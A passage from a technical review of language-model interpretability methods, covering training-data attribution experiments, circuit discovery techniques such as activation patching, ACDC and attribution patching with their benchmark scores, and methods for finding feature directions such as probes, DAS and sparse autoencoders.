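In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) combined retraining with retrieval. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on a copy from which they had removed every sentence they could find with a certain property. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences evidently mattered for these items, so a good method should find those sentences.

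The properties were four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Filtering usually had a clear effect on grammar. In the largest model, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the larger models still learned existential "there", perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. Facts were also hard to remove. Only 52 facts from a general corpus and 261 from Wikipedia had enough support in the corpus to be usable, and accuracy on these fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

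Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the filtered property, for the best of three influence methods.

| Property | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
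| Wh-islands | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Negative polarity | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind | 26% | Lower |

The 86% comes from a minority of the test pairs, because the filtered model got most of them right. BM25 probably scored perfectly on reflexives because subtracting the score for "herself" from the score for "himself" leaves little more than a search for the word "himself", and the filter looked for such words too. On facts, the subtraction hurts BM25. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only "France", so any sentence that mentions France scores well.

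K-FAC was the best influence method for all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar was the best for facts. Comparing gradients without a curvature correction was consistently the weakest method. For reflexives and negative polarity, the methods needed the incorrect sentence as well as the correct one. Nobody supplies such a pair in ordinary use, so the results would probably be worse.

Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were related to the test sentence. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, has no reflexive but has a pronoun that refers back to the boy. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences from Wikipedia named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. An overlapping 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name more weight in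 a very short text. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### When most of a document is irrelevant

Real corpora state the same fact in many places, and a model may have learned it before the experiment began. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for both in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* with a benchmark called CATT. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as that a certain function always returns the same value, and varied how many documents stated each fact. They measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appeared among the $N$ highest-scoring ones.

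As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. With 50 facts, random guessing would give 0.02 at every $N$, so lower odds of guessing correctly do not explain the fall. When Yu and colleagues added distractors, documents worded like the test question but about another function, TRAK's recall fell to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

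One problem is that a document's score averages over all its tokens. If one token in a 100-token document scores 10 and the rest score 0, the document averages 0.1 and ranks below one whose tokens all score 0.2. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document reverses the order, with scores of 1.0 and 0.2.

The training loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, its cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, whose slope with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$. The *negative log-odds*, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, have the slope $-1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. By the chain rule,

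$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\left(-\log \frac{p}{1 - p}\right)$$

The gradient of a token's cross-entropy loss contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. At $p = 0.99$ the factor is 0.01. The better a model has learned a fact, the less the token that states it contributes to the document's gradient. Using the gradient of the negative log-odds instead of the loss removes the factor.

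Yu and colleagues tested both changes on a plain gradient dot product, with 50 documents per fact and distractors:

| Gradient used | Average over all tokens | Average over the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all the datasets, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. They also helped on the factual texts that Park and colleagues had used. Removing EK-FAC's top documents and retraining lowered accuracy by 46% with both changes, compared with 30% without them. For TRAK, negative log-odds alone increased the drop from 8% to 40%. The original TRAK did much worse here than in Park and colleagues' experiment, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Choosing the top tokens made little difference on this dataset, and in practice nobody knows in advance how many tokens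 to keep.

The correction changes what the score estimates. Training follows the cross-entropy gradient, so a token that the finished model already predicts confidently has little further effect on its weights. Negative log-odds probably recover some of the effect the token had before the model learned it, which would explain why the correction improves predictions about retraining.

### Is a partial match an error?

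Many of the texts that count as mistakes in a retrieval test could still have influenced the model. A model can't learn where Paris is from a sentence that mentions only France, but the sentence may make it more likely to answer "France" to any question about a country. In Chang and colleagues' search, 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer. Park and colleagues suggest that models may also combine facts, for example using one text that places the largest pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt to work out which country the pyramid is in. A model might even learn from a text about Bulgarians that someone from Korea is Korean. But some results are plainly noise, such as the announcement of a podcast about comics that TrackStar ranked first for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

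In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested partial matches by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence and discarded those that directly showed the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained. For every phenomenon and in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25, which ranks text by word overlap, reduced accuracy less than removing the influential ones.

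These sentences often shared part of a phenomenon's structure. In one phenomenon, the model had to choose "themselves" over "itself" after a subject that contained a relative clause. The influential sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause. Across the phenomena that could be compared, influential sentences met the structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random ones. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon, since removing its own indirect evidence lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3.

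Dai and colleagues also removed direct examples of the five phenomena that had enough of them, and accuracy fell less than when they removed indirect examples. This does not show that direct examples are less useful, because the researchers chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones by influence. Their filters may also have let some direct examples through. The largest drops tended to occur where the models had barely learned the phenomenon.

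For grammar, then, partial matches can be true causes as a group, so counting them as errors underrates a method. The evidence is less clear for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues' filter removed sentences that named both entities and, for all but the most common entities, sentences that named only one. Their precision figures count only sentences that named both as correct, but we cannot tell from the retraining which kind the model needed. Retraining of any kind also cannot separate shared features from interference, because removing a text that acts only through interference changes the answer too.

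### Judging attribution by its use

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that attribution should identify properties of useful training data that developers can then look for in new corpora. Repeating the most influential texts may not help, because a model that has already learned from them may have little left to gain. A fair test compares attribution with less compute-intensive ways of selecting data at the same total compute, including the compute used for attribution itself. They say their position fails if attribution does not outperform these methods on unseen corpora.

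Matlin and colleagues' main example is Coalson and colleagues' work on toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but damaged the model's general language ability. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers separated these and penalised about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency. But they tested this only on the same slice of web text, and Matlin and colleagues note that a simple toxicity classifier might do as well with fewer resources.

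This standard works well for developers choosing data, but less well for explaining a model. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a change to the data can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Conversely, an accurate account of why a model prefers "are" after "The parents" might not help developers choose its next training text.

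## Finding the components and connections that carry a behaviour

Knowing which training texts influenced a behaviour helps explain where it came from, but not which parts of the finished model predict "are" after "The parents". To find those parts, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small subgraph of the network's computation that carries the behaviour. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, MLP layers or neurons, and its edges are the connections between them. The components all share the residual stream, so even those many layers apart are directly connected. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

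### From a whole model to a circuit

The usual procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the units. Components are fewer and easier to test, while connections also show which component feeds which.
2. Choose paired inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and a behaviour measurement $m$.
3. Intervene. Run the model on one input, replace the output of one component, and record the change in $m$. To test a connection, replace only what one later component receives from it.
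4. Rank the units by their average effect over many pairs.
5. Cut. Keep the top $k$ units, or all those above a threshold.
6. Test the result on new pairs by ablating everything outside the circuit at once.

According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), most circuit research has stayed on a few standard tasks because well-formed pairs of inputs are hard to build. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend searching for a circuit with pairs that differ in one narrow respect, then using more varied pairs for the final test, so that the test changes everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle.

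The final test usually produces two numbers. Let $m(M)$ be the average measurement for the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ the average with every unit ablated, $m(C)$ the average with only the circuit intact, and $m(M \setminus C)$ the average with only the circuit ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

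Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.2, the circuit alone 2.6, and the model without the circuit 0.5. Faithfulness is $2.4/2.8 = 0.86$ and completeness is $0.3/2.8 = 0.11$. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it could produce the behaviour. (This completeness has nothing to do with the property of integrated gradients that goes by the same name.)

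### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation replaces a component's output with another value. *Zero ablation* uses zero, *mean ablation* uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its output on another input, usually the counterfactual one. Suppose a head adds 5 to $m$ on "The parents", 3 on "The parent" and 4 on average. On "The parents", zero ablation then lowers $m$ by 5, mean ablation by 1 and resample ablation by 2. Only resample ablation isolates the effect of grammatical number here. Zero ablation also removes the 3 that the head adds in either case.

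Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, whose results depend on which inputs are averaged. Each sentence they studied contained two names, one of them repeated. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so they averaged over similar sentences with three different names.

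Resample ablation replaces an activation with one the model produced on another input, though a head's output from one sentence may still clash with the other activations, which come from a different sentence. Conmy and colleagues generally prefer this method. But on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, their search method did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs, and recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

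### Breaking a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Copying an activation from one run into another is called *activation patching*, and it works in two directions. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the counterfactual input, and $m(x;\, A \leftarrow x')$ the measurement on $x$ when component $A$ takes its value from $x'$. The two effects are

$$\text{breaking} = m(x) - m(x;\, A \leftarrow x'), \qquad \text{restoring} = m(x';\, A \leftarrow x) - m(x')$$

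Heimersheim and Nanda call these *noising* and *denoising*, and use two logic gates to show that the two methods identify different components. Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual input, and a third component combines their outputs.

| How A and B combine | Break A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0, because B is still 0 |
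| A OR B | Output stays at 1, because B is still 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

Breaking components one at a time finds both inputs to the AND gate but neither input to the OR gate. Restoring them one at a time does the reverse. A component can therefore be necessary or sufficient without being both, so a search in only one direction will miss part of a circuit that contains both gates.

Patching a late component can also restore a behaviour completely while revealing little about how the model computed it. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the right answer because its saved value already includes the head's contribution, while restoring the head alone has no effect.

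### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of sentences.

The researchers worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. Patching the direct route from each head to the logits separates the head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the logit of "Mary". These *name mover heads* attend to a name and copy it. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among a name mover's top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an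 average head.

The name movers must also attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head sets its attention by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position. Patching the routes into the name movers' queries revealed four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer attention away from the repeated name. Those heads depend on earlier ones that detect the repetition. Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that consistently lower the right answer's score.

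When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained. They also used the circuit to find inputs that cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again raised the rate of wrong names from 0.7% to 23%, whereas the rate was 0.4% with an extra mention of "John". Their explanation covers only attention, although the behaviour disappeared when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. They did not investigate what those layers contribute.

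The most surprising result was that ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues call *backup name mover heads*, had taken over, making this an example of the OR gate in a real model. They suspect that the backups arose because the model was trained with dropout, under which a network performs better if it has substitutes.

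Backup heads make important components look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components compensated for about 70% of what an ablation removed, so a head that normally adds 10 would seem to add only 3. In GPT-2 small, this compensation can reverse the ranking of name movers and their backups. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) disrupted heads in clean runs and found an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups. They then held randomly chosen later heads at their clean values during the intervention, so that those heads could not compensate. The effect rose to 1.16 for the name movers and fell to 0.60 for the backups.

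Wang and colleagues also set a stricter test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing any group of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model about equally. This held for random groups and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found groups for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and opposing heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so testing faithfulness alone would not have shown that anything was missing. The work showed that researchers could trace a natural behaviour through a real language model and give most of the parts a role, but also that an explanation could be convincing and still incomplete.

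### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a method called *ACDC* (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole graph $H = M$ and moves from the output towards the input. At each component it removes one incoming edge $e$ by replacing what the edge carries with its value on the counterfactual input. The edge stays out permanently if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

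where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions and $\tau$ is a threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The method thus reproduced weeks of expert work in at least some cases, though a circuit found by hand is an imperfect standard because it may be incomplete. Results also depended heavily on the choice of counterfactual inputs and measurement.

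The OR gate shows why the order of testing can also matter. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A, because B still produces the same output. It then keeps B, because removing B as well would break the behaviour. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed the result.

ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge, which becomes impractical for large models. It also finds only the parts of a circuit, and according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), working out what each part does still largely requires people.

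### Estimating every effect at once

*Attribution patching* replaces the separate runs with the gradient forecast described earlier for a single neuron. If component $u$ has the output $z_u$ on the original input and $z'_u$ on the counterfactual one, its score is

$$s_u = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_u}$$

The score estimates how much $m$ would fall if $u$ took its counterfactual value. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) does the same for the connection from $u$ to a later component $v$, using the gradient with respect to $v$'s input $i_v$:

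$$s_{u \to v} = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial i_v}$$

Computing the edge scores takes no further runs of the model. By the chain rule, a component's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, including the one to the logits. If a head adds 2 to $m$ through one edge and subtracts 2 through another, its component score is therefore 0, but its edge scores show both effects.

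The forecast fails where the slope changes between the two inputs, just as gradient times input failed in the saturation example. Integrated gradients can correct this too, by averaging the slope as a neuron's activation $a$ moves from its counterfactual value $a'$ to its original one:

$$s_a = (a - a') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(x;\, a \leftarrow a' + \alpha(a - a'))}{\partial a}\, d\alpha$$

For one neuron, this integral equals the true patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Moving every neuron separately would take even more passes than patching, so researchers move many at once, and the scores divide their joint effect among them. Another version, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the input embeddings, which changes all the activations in turn.

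*RelP* avoids the averaging. It replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input, then takes an ordinary gradient. It does this by freezing part of the operation, which means treating that part as a constant:

| Operation | What it computes | What RelP freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Each coordinate divided by the overall size of the vector | The overall size |
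| SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 | $\sigma(x)$ |
| Attention | A weighted sum of what the head reads | The weights |

At $x = 2$, SiLU outputs 1.76. Its true slope is 1.09, which predicts a fall of 2.18 if $x$ dropped to 0, while the frozen slope, $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, predicts the correct fall of 1.76. But if $x$ dropped only to 1, the output would fall by 1.03, and the true slope's prediction of 1.09 would be closer than the frozen slope's 0.88. Where two varying quantities are multiplied together, RelP also halves the gradient, which splits the credit between them instead of giving each the full amount.

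Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On the agreement benchmark, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP found better circuits than integrated gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten. Connections were harder to reduce, and reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 edges between neurons, far too many for a person to read.

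RelP as defined here freezes the attention weights, so no gradient flows through them and the method assigns no attribution to connections that work by changing them. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, it would miss the connection from the heads in layers 7 and 8 to the name movers, because those heads change where the name movers attend.

### Learning which parts to keep

All of these scores measure units one at a time, or nearly so. *Mask learning* searches for a good set directly. Each component $H$ receives an adjustable weight $\alpha_H$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes a mixture:

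$$\alpha_H \, z_H + (1 - \alpha_H)\, z'_H$$

Here $z_H$ is what the component computes in the current run and $z'_H$ is its saved value from the counterfactual input. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards zero. The model's own weights stay fixed. The penalty's strength determines the circuit's size, so each new size needs another round of training, which can be unstable.

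Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, remove the penalty by training for all sizes together. Every component starts with a score of $s_H = 0$. Each training step then does the following:

1. Draw a random budget $k$, between 1 and one less than the number of components, and a random pair of inputs.
2. Find the constant $c$ for which the weights $\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c)$ add up to $k$.
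3. Run the model on the original input with every component mixed according to its weight.
4. Compute the loss, which is lower when the mixed model favours the original answer more strongly.
5. Follow the gradient back to the scores and adjust them.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives a $c$ of about −1.11 and weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives a $c$ of about 1.11 and weights of 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every weight without changing their order, so the final scores define nested circuits of every size, like the dolls in the method's name.

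The method is closely related to integrated gradients. At the start, equal scores give every component the same weight, and varying the budget moves all the components together from their counterfactual values towards their original ones. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift. Further training can then account for how components work together. Training ordinary masks for many separate sizes took about 50 times as much computation but gave worse results.

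### A common benchmark and its scoring

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares circuit methods on the same models and inputs. Its circuit track, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The track includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the items correctly. This leaves 12 combinations, counting addition and subtraction as separate tasks, and easy and hard science questions as separate tasks too. The benchmark supplies the counterfactual inputs. Researchers upload scores for the components or edges, and the organisers measure faithfulness on hidden test items for circuits of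 nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model.

The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. In the 2025 shared task, three teams entered eight circuit methods. These were some of the CPR scores on indirect objects:

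| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one edge at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Best ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 |

The ensemble averaged three versions of EAP with a learned mask. In Qwen, exact patching did worse than EAP-IG-inputs, so measuring each edge accurately does not guarantee a good circuit. Another team focused on selecting edges, discarding those whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and often achieved a very low CMD.

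In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka Attribution led the official ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared its published circuits with two other methods on MIB's public test items, and Matryoshka Attribution still had the highest CPR.

A score of 5.6 is possible because a logit difference has no upper limit. A circuit that leaves out the heads that push against the right answer can have a larger logit difference than the full model. If the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the ablated model and 8.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3. CPR counts this *overshoot* as success, and Matryoshka Attribution's training on MIB directly rewards a larger logit difference.

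CPR also favours large circuits. The tested sizes are spaced roughly by factors of two, but the area uses an ordinary linear scale, so the range from 50% to 100% of the model has half the weight and everything below 1% has less than a hundredth. Three invented rankings show what follows:

| Faithfulness at different circuit sizes | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from 0.1% upwards | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 up to 5%, then 1 from 10% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
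| 0 up to 5%, 3 from 10% to 50%, 1 at 100% | 2.28 | 1.42 |

The second ranking needs a circuit 100 times as large as the first but loses only 7% of the score. The third is no better at finding small circuits and misrepresents the model's behaviour, yet it has by far the highest CPR.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR came from overshoot. Its average CMD over the 12 combinations was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method, *JuntaLearner*, which learns which groups of components do the most damage when patched together. Random circuits scored about 0.7 in the 2025 shared task, though on different test items. But on MIB, Matryoshka Attribution's faithfulness also rose earlier than JuntaLearner's, and it still did better when they capped faithfulness at 1 and gave small circuits more weight. These changes address two objections to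 CPR that Arora and colleagues had raised themselves. On Arora and colleagues' own measure, which counts how often small circuits favour the right answer, their method was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind.

The ranking changes again when the test removes the circuit instead of keeping it. On 15 other combinations of models and tasks, JuntaLearner's default version removed more of the behaviour than Matryoshka Attribution, with average scores of 0.65 and 0.55. This is partly because each method is trained on the test it does well on. Exact patching of one head at a time, keeping the signs of the effects, scored 0.64, so accounting for interactions between heads raised the average only slightly. On Llama 3.1 8B, though, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97.

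### Heads and neurons with several jobs

A circuit diagram gives each head one role, based on what the head did on one set of prompts. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes *induction heads*, which researchers already knew could continue repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In the indirect-object circuit, the same heads instead signal where the repeated name first appeared. Someone who studied only one of these tasks would have missed what the heads do in the other.

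Removing a circuit can therefore damage unrelated behaviours. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. If removing a circuit destroys 89% of performance on agreement and an average of 50% on the other tasks, the score is 0.39. On Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP with integrated gradients was among the best methods at disabling four of five tasks, but its score was negative on three, meaning that removing its circuits harmed the other tasks more than the target task. Circuits for different tasks shared many heads. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP layer alone disabled every task they tested, so that layer is necessary for agreement but not specific to it.

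The choice of ablation determines how far these other jobs disturb the measurement. If a head's output is a sum of feature directions $w_i$ with strengths $f_i$, swapping in its value from the counterfactual input changes the output by

$$\sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\, w_i$$

Any feature with the same strength in both inputs cancels out. A well-matched pair such as "The parents" and "The parent" therefore isolates the head's contribution to number even if the head is polysemantic, whereas zero ablation removes everything the head writes. But because of superposition, later components that read an overlapping direction also respond to the change, so part of the measured effect on $m$ may be interference.

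A neuron's activation can also stay the same when the features it helps represent change. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, the first coordinate was $f_A - 0.5 f_B - 0.5 f_C$. If A rises by 1 and B by 2 between the two inputs, that coordinate does not change, so patching it has no effect and the neuron is left out of the circuit, even though it helps represent both features. A circuit of neurons can therefore be faithful on its test prompts and still poorly describe which features the model used.

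## Finding directions that stand for features

Because a feature is usually spread across many neurons, researchers also look for the direction that represents it. This relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the assumption that such a direction exists.

### How far features are directions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute because a feature without a direction in one model is little evidence about other features or models. Garg and colleagues instead divide the hypothesis into a claim that activations are sums of feature directions and a claim that a linear readout can recover each feature's strength.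 The earlier example of two features in one dimension satisfies only the first claim.

Researchers have good reasons to expect features to be stored as directions. Networks consist largely of linear maps, so the next layer can easily read a feature stored this way, and researchers have found directions for sentiment, grammatical number, and the latitude and longitude of places. A failed search may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues give the example of a transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's 99% of the time.

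Some features seem to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at $(1, 0)$ and each later day is a seventh of a turn further round, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, and no other single direction puts the seven days in order either. With both coordinates, "three days later" is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn. Shi and colleagues report that patching only the plane of the circle changed the models' answers on two tasks, so the models use the information in that plane. But they add that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, so the interpretation remains disputed. Other researchers have found spirals for numbers in addition problems and, in an older type of network, concentric rings for a token's position.

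*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong hypothesis is almost certainly false for transformers, but that directions approximate many features well over a useful range. Whether the approximation is good enough therefore depends on the feature.

### Directions from labelled examples

If researchers can label inputs as singular or plural, they can train a linear probe on the activations $h$:

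$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The vector $w$ is the probe's direction. An even simpler method is the *difference of means*, which subtracts the average activation on singular inputs from the average on plural ones. It involves no training. (The same subtraction produces *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits.)

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, a plural noun adds $(2, 0)$ to the activation, and a noun that refers to people adds $(2, 2)$.

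| Noun | $h$ | Readout along $(1, 0)$ | Readout along $(1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| stone | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| parent | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| stones | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| parents | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The singular mean is $(1, 1)$ and the plural mean is $(3, 1)$. Their difference, $(2, 0)$, is what a plural noun adds. But this direction makes a poor readout, because "parent" and "stones" both score 2 along it. A probe fitted by least squares finds the direction $(1, -1)$, up to scale. This direction is unaffected by the people feature and separates singular from plural perfectly.

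For changing the activation, the difference of means is better. Adding $(2, 0)$ to "stone" gives the activation of "stones". Adding $(1, -1)$ also makes the readout plural, but

$$(1, -1) = (2, 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(2, 2)$$

so it pushes the people feature to minus a half as well. When features overlap, the direction that reads a feature best is therefore not the one that changes it most cleanly.

The difference of means also depends on balanced data. With only "stone" and "parents" as examples, it would be $(4, 2)$, a blend of both features. And it misses any property that doesn't change the mean, such as when one group of activations forms a ring around the other.

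The method can work very well with suitable data. Shi and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues applied it to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where earlier circuit research had already identified the relevant properties. They gave each value of each property a vector, calculated as the mean activation for that value minus the overall mean. Activations rebuilt from these vectors preserved the behaviour, removing the vectors destroyed it, and editing two of them had much the same effect as patching in a counterfactual activation.

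### Directions from interventions

A probe learns from labels, without any regard to what the rest of the model does with the activation. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, instead trains directions on the model's output after an intervention:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, and pick one of its variables. For two-digit addition, the variable could be whether to carry a one.
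2. Choose a layer and a token, and start with a few random directions at right angles to each other. They form the columns of a matrix $R$.
3. Run the model on a base input and a counterfactual input, which gives the activations $h$ and $h'$. In the base run, swap only the part that lies along the chosen directions:

$$h \leftarrow h + R R^\top (h' - h)$$

4. Compare the model's output with what the algorithm would give if its variable took the counterfactual value.
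5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the two agree more often, and repeat with other pairs.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate this with the base input 17 + 25 and the counterfactual 30 + 47. Only the base requires a carry. If the directions hold only the carry, the swap should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

Suppose later layers read the number of each noun in the table as the first coordinate minus the second. Swapping "parents" into "stone" along $(1, 0)$ gives $(4, 0)$, which those layers read as 4. Swapping along $(1, -1)$ gives $(1, -1)$, which they read as 2, the value of a real plural. DAS would therefore favour $(1, -1)$, the direction that later layers read. The search that found a single direction for number in Pythia-1b worked similarly.

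DAS can only find variables that someone has thought of, and it needs pairs of inputs on which the proposed algorithm gives different answers. Researchers who don't know in advance what a layer represents need a method that doesn't require labels.

### Learning a dictionary without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from activations alone. Each entry is a *latent*, a deliberately neutral word, because an entry may or may not match one of the model's features. The autoencoder has two parts. Its *encoder* computes a strength for each latent from the activation $\mathbf{x}$, and its *decoder* rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

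$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

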